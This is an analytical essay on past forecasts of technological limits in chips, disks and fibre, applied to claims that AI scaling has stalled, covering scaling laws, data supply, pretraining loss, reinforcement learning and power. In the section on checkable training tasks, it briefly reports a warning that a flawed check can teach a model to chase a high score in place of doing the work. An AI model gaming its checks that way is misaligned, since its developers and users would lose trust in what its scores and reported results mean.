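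This demand does more to explain HAMR's expansion than its invention. Seagate's revenue was $14.9 billion in 2012, about $9 billion in the 2025 financial year and $12.2 billion in 2026. The company developed HAMR through the weaker years and began volume shipments before revenue recovered. It would have had little reason to do this if it had expected disks to disappear, but the fragile antenna in the recording head would have delayed HAMR even if demand had been strong.

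### Can the market pay for the next step?

These cases suggest that companies use a way past a limit only while sales grow fast enough to pay for it. In 2001 the semiconductor roadmap questioned whether the industry could afford another 15 years of rising costs. Doering, who helped write it, thought it "entirely likely" that progress would end because manufacturing costs outstripped the benefits, before engineers ran out of ideas.

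Doering put annual chip sales at about $200 billion and their long-run growth at 15 per cent, which would have brought them to about $800 billion ten years later, in 2011. They reached only about $300 billion. At the rate of Rock's law, the cost of a factory would have risen 5.7-fold over the same ten years, so the same share of the industry's revenue would have paid for only about a quarter as many leading-edge factories.

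Chips kept getting denser anyway, so the rule is too simple. Industry sales could grow more slowly than the cost of a factory, as long as fewer companies built factories and each served more of the market. Doering's concern was still reasonable, because most companies did reach a cost limit and dropped out, while the few that remained could afford to continue. This consolidation cannot go on much longer, since only three companies still manufacture leading-edge processors. Those three will have to cover further cost increases with higher sales, higher prices or a larger share of revenue.

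Cost also helps explain why chipmakers chose immersion over 157-nanometre light, gave up on 450-millimetre wafers and paid for double patterning while EUV was late. But money alone was not enough, since IBM's billion-dollar X-ray programme failed while the chip market was growing quickly.

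## What separated the limits that fell from those that held

Money therefore explains only part of the difference between the limits that fell and those that held. Five questions help to compare the cases, and each suggests a prediction:

1. Does the forecast follow from physical law alone, or from law plus the values of the day? Those values can change, so engineers should pass a number that depends on them.
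2. How many quantities in the formula can engineers still change? If there are two or more, they should pass the number.
3. Does the limit apply to what users want, or only to one way of supplying it? If it applies to one way only, users should get what they want by another.
4. Was a rival technique already working in a laboratory? If so, it should take over.
5. Could the market pay for the next step? If so, progress should continue.

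The cases ended in one of three ways. In some, the prediction rested on a wrong assumption, and the same method went well past the predicted number. In others, the limit was real and the method stopped near that number, but engineers gave users what they wanted in another way. In the rest, engineers found no way around the limit, and users didn't get what they wanted. In the table, a cross marks a wrong prediction.

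| Limit | Law alone? | Quantities open to change | One way only? | Rival in a laboratory? | Could the market pay? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One micron, optical lithography | No | 3 | Yes | Yes ✗ | Yes | Assumption wrong |
| 36 gigabits per square inch, longitudinal disks | No | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumption wrong |
| Two-beam floor, one exposure | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sidestepped |
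| Thinnest silicon dioxide insulator | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sidestepped |
| 1 terabit per square inch, perpendicular disks | No ✗ | 2 ✗ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sidestepped |
| 5 bits per symbol, one light path in glass | No ✗ | 2 ✗ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sidestepped |
| Processor clock speed | No ✗ | 1 | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No | Bound |

The count includes only the quantities that engineers could change within the method the forecast covered. The 1977 forecast covered optical lithography of any kind, so engineers could change the wavelength, the aperture and k1. The two-beam floor applies to a single exposure at a given wavelength and aperture, so engineers have nothing left to change.

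### Where the tests go wrong

Two of the questions have the same answer in every row, so they don't help distinguish the limits that fell from those that held. Each limit applied to only one way of supplying what users wanted, and in each case a competing method existed in a laboratory. A forecaster who ignored the physics and always predicted further progress would have been right in six of the seven cases.

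A laboratory technology can run much faster than commercial chips and still not replace them. In *Cold numbers*, a history of superconducting computers, De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues (2019) report that Soviet researchers built a superconducting circuit in 1986 that ran at up to 30 gigahertz. That is almost five times the peak speed of Intel's 2024 processor. But such circuits worked only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and ordinary buyers would not pay for the cooling.

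Chipmakers did find another way to supply computing power, by putting several cores on a chip, but it helps only with work that programmers can divide. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls Gene Amdahl's point from 1967 that speeding up one part of a program does little for the whole. If a share p of the work can run on N cores at once, then:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

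When 90 per cent of a program's work can be divided among cores, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Using multiple cores therefore got engineers past the clock-speed limit only for work that could be divided.

The question about the market correctly separates every limit that fell from those that held, but only because we now know the answers. In 2007, Burn Lin, who compared double patterning to the Concorde, would have wrongly answered "no" for the two-beam floor.

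A better test than counting the quantities that can change is to estimate how much the result would improve if each of them moved as far as it plausibly could. With hindsight, this test sorts all seven cases correctly. Counting is too crude because it ignores how far each quantity can move and how much difference that makes. Changes to the aperture and k1 made the 1977 limit six times finer, whereas halving the amplifier noise in a fibre adds only about 13 per cent to its capacity.

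This question is much harder to answer in advance. Thompson and Best answered it for hard disks in 2000, and their range for longitudinal recording was right. But the experts of 1977 would have said that lenses were a mature technology with little room for improvement.

### Limits that stood while the forecasts failed

The forecasts based on the two-beam floor and the single-path fibre limit are hard to classify as right or wrong. Both formulas were sound, but each forecast also relied on an assumption about what people would do. The forecast that optical lithography would end at the two-beam floor assumed that chipmakers would print each layer in one exposure. The forecast of a capacity crunch assumed that operators would run short of affordable parallel paths.

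The semiconductor roadmap's 9-nanometre gate is a similar case, because chipmakers got most of the planned density without it.

Whether a limit falls or holds matters because working around one that holds can be slow or expensive. Disk density kept growing quickly as the assumption made in 1997 ceased to hold, but it almost stopped growing for nine years when perpendicular recording reached its real limit. Changing the gate insulator in chips caused no such pause. Fibre operators could add parallel paths immediately, but doing so no longer lowers the cost per bit much.

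### Constant, Christensen and Markov

The historian Edward Constant argued that science can reveal a technology's limit before anyone reaches it. He called this a "presumptive anomaly". De Liso and colleagues quote his 1980 book on the jet engine: "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist".

Constant's example was the propeller. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1940s, piston engines went from 350 to 3,500 horsepower and aircraft from 200 to 400 miles an hour. Aerodynamicists had meanwhile worked out that propellers would stop working normally near the speed of sound, about 770 miles an hour at sea level. Aircraft were then flying at no more than half that speed, but engineers began to develop jets anyway. Jets avoided the limit, which was real for propellers. Turbine-driven propellers are still used on short routes, according to *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*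 (2010).

IBM reasoned the same way about silicon and was wrong. From 1964 to 1983 it spent about $300 million on a computer made of superconducting switches, partly because physicists were warning by the 1970s that semiconductors would soon stop improving. In 1980 IBM's Wilhelm Anacker estimated that a semiconductor mainframe performing 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, too much to remove from tightly packed circuits, while a superconducting one would give off less than 10 watts. IBM also expected semiconductors to cost more than superconducting parts, and did not foresee that a transistor would cost less than half a cent by the mid-1970s.

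Anacker was right about the problem, since heat did stop the rise in clock speeds about 25 years later. But he based his figure on the semiconductor circuits of the day. From 1994 IBM moved its mainframes to CMOS circuits, which needed far less power for the same work. Engineers could still greatly reduce the power a computation needs, whereas they cannot change the speed of sound, which set the propeller's limit. De Liso and colleagues consider IBM's bet reasonable given what the company knew, but about 35 years too early.

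In his 1992 study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen was much less hopeful about predicting limits. According to Henderson's summary, individual components often improved dramatically and unexpectedly, and Christensen thought the technology "too complex" to forecast accurately. Thompson and Best's success is some evidence against this, but they forecast the density of a whole drive about five years ahead. Forecasting one component, or twenty years ahead, would have been harder.

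Markov, who studies chip design, calls a limit tight if it is close enough to current practice to affect designs, and loose if it is so far away that engineers can ignore it. Markov finds that engineers can often get round the limits of a particular technology, while limits derived from first principles are usually very loose.

Erasing one bit, for example, must release at least kT × ln 2 of heat, or 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a billion logic gates each erased a bit three billion times a second, the minimum would be about 9 milliwatts. A real chip may use 100 watts, more than 10,000 times as much. Limits on Moore's law as a whole are looser still. Markov cites a calculation by Lloyd that gives it another 150 years and one by Krauss and Starkman that gives it 600. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead gives 2250 as Lloyd's final date. The two dates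 for Lloyd's limit are decades apart, but the difference doesn't affect chip design.

Markov's example of a reasonably tight limit comes from a 1988 result by Fisher on parallel computing. Suppose engineers spread a computation of T steps over many small processors on a flat chip:

1. In t steps, a signal can travel a distance proportional to t, so it can reach about t² processors.
2. Each processor can do at most t steps in that time, so together they do at most about t³.
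3. Finishing all T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps.

Ignoring constant factors, a computation that takes a trillion steps in sequence needs at least 10,000 parallel steps on a flat chip (the cube root) and 1,000 on a chip with unlimited layers (the fourth root). This bound depends only on geometry and the time signals take to travel, so better transistors cannot get round it. It also limits how far extra cores can make up for clock speeds that have stopped rising.

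Markov's account of lithography is less convincing. He puts the diffraction limit for 193-nanometre light at 69 nanometres, the wavelength divided by 2.8, and treats the "22-nanometre" generation as proof that engineers broke it. But 69 nanometres corresponds to a k1 of 0.5, which slanted light and phase-shift masks can beat. Intel's "22-nanometre" chips had a half-pitch of 40 nanometres, still above the two-beam minimum of 36, so engineers had disproved an assumption about illumination without breaking the law of diffraction.

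Constant treats an approaching limit as a reason to develop a different system, while Markov advises engineers to examine the limit's assumptions and warns that new technologies may have limits nobody has found yet. Markov's advice would have helped IBM with both X-rays and superconductors. But engineers who only refined propellers or perpendicular disks would have gained little, so the choice depends on how much the old method can still improve.

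### Why failed forecasts are easier to remember

The most serious objection to learning from these cases is that they are not a fair sample, because people enjoy retelling forecasts that failed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, for example, describes an industry panel whose members were quick to bring up earlier predictions of the end of Moore's law. Correct forecasts are less interesting to retell because a limit looks obvious once the technology has stopped improving.

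Remembering failed forecasts more often than correct ones can badly distort the record. Suppose experts predict 100 limits, of which 70 hold and 30 fail. If people still talk about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, they remember 15 failures and three or four successes. About 80 per cent of the remembered forecasts are wrong, compared with 30 per cent of all the forecasts.

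Counting forecasts also exaggerates the failures, because people keep making new forecasts about a technology that keeps improving. If experts wrongly predict the end of a technology nine times and are right the tenth, nine in ten forecasts are wrong even though the technology did have a limit. Optical lithography alone accounts for many of the failed forecasts in this history.

The choice of industries adds to the problem, because chips, disks and fibres all had customers who would pay for more of the same thing every year. In air travel, jet engines removed the propeller's speed limit, but the only supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, were retired, and passenger aircraft still fly below the speed of sound. A history of aircraft speed would make limits look much firmer than a history of chips does.

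### Is there a base rate?

A fair test would collect forecasts of physical limits before anyone knew the outcomes, then score them all. No known study has done this. Researchers have scored other technology forecasts, but nearly all of those were predictions that something would arrive, rather than that progress would stop.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine factors and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. According to a summary of its scores in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. A forecast succeeded if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the interval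 it covered, so one made in 2000 for 2020 could be up to six years out. Fye and colleagues also found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later.

Other studies give different figures, partly because their scoring rules differ. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examined 100 innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, though about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct. Kott and Perconti found high accuracy in 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, but they counted a technology as available once a complete system had passed its tests, even if no army had adopted it.

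Only one study in Kott and Perconti's review clearly included predictions that something would not happen, and it covered mental health care, which has little in common with lithography. Parente and Anderson-Parente followed 18 scenarios from 1981 to 2011, half of which forecasters had expected not to occur. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Kott and Perconti do not say how the five errors were divided between positive and negative predictions, so between four and nine of the nine negative predictions were correct.

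The success rate of predictions that a technology will arrive can't be applied directly to predictions that a limit will hold. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that ruling out a technology means ruling out every possible version of it, including those nobody has imagined, while a predicted arrival needs only one version to work. But the paper also warns that obstacles can be as hard to foresee as solutions, so this is no reason to assume that progress will continue. Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions only 7 per cent accurate and noted that they relied on exponential progress continuing.

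The seven cases in the table cannot supply a base rate either, because they are not a random sample. Engineers went well past the predicted limit in two of them. Even if the sample were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 4 to 71 per cent.

The cases do support the weaker claim that a correct formula and expert agreement are not enough to show that a limit will hold. A predicted date also deserves less trust than the limit itself, especially when the date is more than ten years away. Expertise may not help much with dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a review of 95 predictions about AI in which experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts.

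### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts by attracting money for research that solves the problem. The warning then looks wrong, even though it was useful. Red cells in the semiconductor roadmap were meant to prompt such research by marking where progress would stop unless someone found a solution. Hafnium insulators were such a solution, so they did not prove the warning about silicon dioxide wrong.

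The threat of a new technology can also push makers of the old one to improve it, which economists call the sailing-ship effect. De Liso and colleagues ask whether IBM's superconducting project had this effect on semiconductors. When IBM publicised the project in *Scientific American* in 1980, chipmakers learned that the world's largest computer company might stop needing their products. The timing fits, but chipmakers were already competing hard with one another, so the effect may have been small.

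It is difficult to say how many of the forecasts failed because they prompted engineers to solve the problem. Chipmakers' tighter control of focus was probably a response to the approaching limit, but Nikon and Canon, two optics companies, made better lenses at least as much because they were entering a growing market. Warnings also do not always lead to a solution. Engineers had known since 1974 about the leakage that later stopped voltages from falling, and years of research on new kinds of transistor have not removed it.

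Henderson warns that belief in a predicted limit may also fulfil itself by steering investment away from the technology, as Christensen had found inside disk drive firms. Optical lithography continued to advance despite IBM's spending on X-ray lithography, because other companies kept improving lenses and resists. A forecast is more likely to fulfil itself where one company or funder decides what the whole field invests in.

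Optimistic forecasts can fulfil themselves too. The standard example is Moore's law, which companies turned into a production target, though Mollick (2006) questions whether it deserves its reputation for accuracy. Expectations of steady progress also helped semiconductors against their rivals. Growing sales paid for more research than developers of superconducting computers could fund. After IBM withdrew from the field, Japanese researchers built a working superconducting microprocessor with 24,000 switches, but no mass market followed. With as much funding as semiconductors, superconducting computers might have become practical or might have run into limits of their own.

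## Judging claims that AI scaling has hit a wall

AI companies have had far more money than the developers of superconducting computers, and have spent much of it on the expectation that larger systems work better. A language model learns from text to predict what comes next. To scale one up, developers increase three things:

- the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words)
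- the computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations)

Forecasters have named several limits that might stop this from working.

### The scaling curves

Researchers measure a model's prediction errors by its loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is the average of these values (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

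Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a power law:

Loss ∝ 1 / C^0.05

The loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training, divided in the best way between a larger model and more data. This relation held over a hundred-millionfold range of computation. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

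Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. They had used the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

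They also added a floor to the formula:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to the experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. It is the closest thing in the formula to a law limit, but it applies only to predicting a given kind of text. Its value is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for their fit.

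The floor greatly affects how much computation an improvement takes. Kaplan and colleagues' curve has no floor, which means the whole loss is reducible. If half of today's loss is irreducible, a 3.4 per cent fall in the total is a fall of almost 7 per cent in the reducible part. Halving the reducible part then takes about a thousand times the computation, instead of a million times.

Both curves describe a cost limit, because more computation helps at every point above the floor. Suppose a training run costs $100 million. At a million times the price, halving the loss would cost $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. Nobody will pay that, but better methods keep lowering the price. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate,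 better methods alone would cut the computation needed by a factor of a million in about 15 years, though the estimate's wide range implies anything from 7.5 to 60 years.

### Running out of text

Villalobos and colleagues also made the most careful forecast of a data limit, which they later updated with figures for 2024. They estimated the text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, by multiplying the number of pages by the text on each:

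250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number gave a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to be useful, but a model can be trained on good text several times. Adjusting for both gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of the time held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand would reach the stock in about four years. The full forecast put the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The table shows how the simple calculation's result changes with different inputs, assuming the stock doesn't grow.

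| Effective stock | Growth in demand per year | Stock used up |
|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion tokens | 2.4-fold | 2028 |
| 800 trillion tokens | 2.4-fold | 2029 |
| 4,000 trillion tokens | 2.4-fold | about 2031 |
| 400 trillion tokens | 1.5-fold | 2033 |

Finding ten times as much text delays the date by less than three years, while slower growth in demand delays it by five. Using private messages and closed social media would add only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy.

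The forecast assumed that people write the text, that the text is public, and that demand follows its past trend or the expected growth in computation. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get round the shortage with text written by models, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and they did not predict that AI progress would stop. In 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 per cent.

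It is too early to judge this forecast, but recent disclosures give a rough idea of demand for data. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who led the 2020 study with Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the effective stock.

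However, developers often train smaller models on far more data than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models have up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At that upper end, the same computation would use ten times as much data, or 180 trillion tokens, nearly half the stock. Whether text is already scarce therefore depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which companies rarely publish.

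Patel and Han also tested how much improvements in data had contributed to progress. They paired model designs with public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using each pairing. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models. But if the result holds at full scale, a data shortage would do more harm than one would expect from the token count alone, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by filtering it.

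Synthetic data, which is generated by models, could remove that limit. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence. When models are trained repeatedly on their own output, their writing can become repetitive and less like human writing. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. AI companies now use it widely. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace new human text without making models worse, which they call a crucial question.

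### Weaker returns from pretraining

Predicting text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models at OpenAI and other leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. That December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet to supply training data.

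Claims that AI scaling had hit a wall were about the improvement from one model generation to the next, and they included no formula. To conclude that AI had hit a wall, one had to assume that the disappointing training runs showed the limits of the method and that pretraining would remain the main source of progress.

Two years later, OpenAI published figures that largely confirm the slowdown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they are almost three years apart.

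From February 2026 the loss fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster than before. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That drop means the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

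The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had an engineering problem and solved it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the 2024 reports were right that training runs had disappointed, but the cause was engineering rather than a limit of the method. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change could distort the earlier part of the curve, but it came too early to explain the drop in 2026.

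Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. In December 2026 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published the loss of its models in reply to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The table gives some of the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company, because each company uses its own test text.

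| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Three Anthropic models in a row had a loss of 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025, when the reports of a wall appeared. By April 2026 the loss had fallen to 0.250, and it has kept falling. Changes in loss also did not match changes in capability. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4o and o3, yet the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a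 model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability, but not its maximum.

### The methods that followed

Most of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the model's code. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, so developers need problems and checks instead of more human text.

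Good checks are hard to build. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned that one flawed check can teach a model to get a high score instead of doing the work. The method is also harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as with an essay or a business plan.

Developers also began to use more computation for each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and it can try several approaches. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise the right solution. The model then has a 65 per cent chance of solving the problem within ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 44. Using more computation per answer is another way to improve results without a larger model, but it also has diminishing returns.

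The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the original capability index, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90 per cent faster. Progress on the index had therefore already sped up when newspapers reported that pretraining was slowing down.

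### Shortages of power and chips

Villalobos and colleagues also listed limits on the supply of computation: the energy efficiency of chips, the electricity that grids can deliver, the output of chip factories and the money available. Power is the easiest of these to calculate:

Power = computation / (operations per joule × training time)

A training run that used the entire effective stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, according to one projection. At 400 billion operations per joule, a rough figure for data-centre equipment of the mid-2020s, completing that run in 100 days would require about 14 gigawatts, the output of some fourteen large nuclear reactors. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 29 megawatts under the same assumptions.

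Engineers can change every term in this formula by using more efficient chips, training for longer or finding a method that needs less computation. Chip efficiency has become harder to improve since Dennard scaling ended, but today's chips still produce far more heat than the minimum that physics requires for erasing a bit. The power limit is therefore partly a method limit and partly a cost limit.

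The modest size of recent runs suggests that power did not limit the training of most Claude models in 2026. But computation may still be scarce. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and to serve their customers.

These shortages limit how fast growth happens more than how far it can eventually go. Upgrading an American power grid takes years of planning and construction. Chip output also grows slowly, since ASML plans to make only about 30 per cent more of its most important machines in each of the next two years. An AI company that wants several times as much computation each year has to get most of it from better chips, higher spending or a larger share of existing production.

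### How far the comparison with chips and disks holds

The case for the comparison is that AI developers, like lithography engineers, can change several quantities at once. In Patel and Han's experiment, the gains from data and from model design were mostly independent, so together they cut the computation needed about 44-fold in six years. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added further gains. Several rich companies are trying different combinations, so one company's failed approach need not stop the others. Similarly, Nikon and Canon improved lenses while IBM funded X-ray lithography.

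The pretraining claim of 2024 also resembles the one-micron forecast. Experienced people saw that current methods were giving smaller gains, and some observers took this for a limit on the whole technology. The formula remained valid in both cases, but the values in it changed.

But the comparison is weaker in four respects. First, AI has no equivalent of the half-pitch. Engineers can agree that 36 nanometres is finer than 50 and by how much, but what a ten-point gain on a capability index means depends on which tests its makers included and how they combined them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Without a common unit, both sides can claim to be right. For 2024, using figures published since, a sceptic can point to OpenAI's nearly flat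 loss and an optimist to the accelerating index.

The scaling curves also have no physical theory behind them. The two-beam floor follows from the behaviour of waves, and the lifetime of a magnetic grain follows from the physics of heat, whereas the exponent of 0.05 is a fit to experiments on one type of model. Nobody can derive from it either a ceiling or a guarantee of further progress. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that their curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

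AI companies may run out of money for scaling sooner than chipmakers did. If a company's spending on computation triples every year while its revenue doubles, spending as a share of revenue grows 7.6-fold in five years. Investors can cover the difference for a while. Chipmakers coped with rising costs by consolidating, but AI companies have less room to do that because only a few of them train the largest models.

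Finally, the record of AI scaling is short. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling curves less than seven years ago, whereas Moore's law has run for about sixty. Early data from any S-curve fit a low ceiling and a high one almost equally well.

### The strongest cases on both sides

Sceptics can accept all the progress since 2024 and still expect it to slow. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that companies have been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which speeds up progress temporarily. For example, suppose pretraining a model takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning at first takes 1.

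| Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase barely changes the total budget, while the third multiplies it by more than five. If each tenfold increase yields roughly the same gain, progress looks fast while the method uses a small share of the budget and slows once it uses as much as pretraining.

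The timing fits this account. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, as one would expect if Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If gw is right that OpenAI's fall in loss this year came from catching up, that gain cannot be repeated either. The weak point in the sceptics' argument is that they have to explain each new source of progress as the last one, a mistake Lin and Moore made several times about lithography.

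Optimists can answer that two companies have lowered their loss markedly this year, and that Anthropic mostly used runs below 10²⁶ FLOP to do it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, a model from 2023, used about half that much computation. Most of the improvement since then must therefore have come from better methods and data, which leaves companies room to use more computation as well. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 500 times larger than one of 10²⁶. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent still applied, that increase alone would lower the loss by 27 per cent, more than the 23 per cent drop in OpenAI's loss between GPT-3.5 and the first solutions of open mathematical problems.

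AI systems may also help find the next improvement. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past gains in data came from experiments an automated researcher could run, such as training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. So far the evidence that AI's help has sped up progress is weak. Popst notes that the capability index accelerated at least 18 months before AI was much help to programmers, so something else must have caused that first acceleration. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has not brought an equally large acceleration in the index, according to an analysis by METR, the group that published Cotra and Denain's calculation.

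Current evidence supports the optimists' view that scaling had not stopped in 2024. It is still unclear how long the newer methods will keep working, because companies publish little about how much computation they use for reinforcement learning.

### What would show a real limit

One company's flat curve is poor evidence, since OpenAI's stayed flat for about three years and then dropped. The evidence would be stronger if loss on the same test text stopped falling at several companies at once, even as they used more computation and tried different designs. If the loss settled near the same value each time, that value would probably be the floor, E. Even then, to show that scaling had hit a wall, companies would also have to show that reinforcement learning had stopped making their models more capable.

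The decisive experiment on data would be to train large models on a fixed stock of human text plus increasing amounts of synthetic text. If performance levelled off no matter how researchers produced and filtered the synthetic text, the supply of human text would be a binding limit. For reinforcement learning, the evidence of a limit would be smaller gains from each tenfold increase in computation, especially once it uses more computation than pretraining. A widening gap between checkable tasks and all others would point to a limit of the method, because models would be improving only where a program can mark their work.

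If cost were the limit, companies would know how to train a better model and have the chips and power to do it, but would choose not to because customers would not pay enough for the improvement. Companies can also pause for other reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety, so a gap between releases does not by itself show that a company has run out of ways to improve its models.
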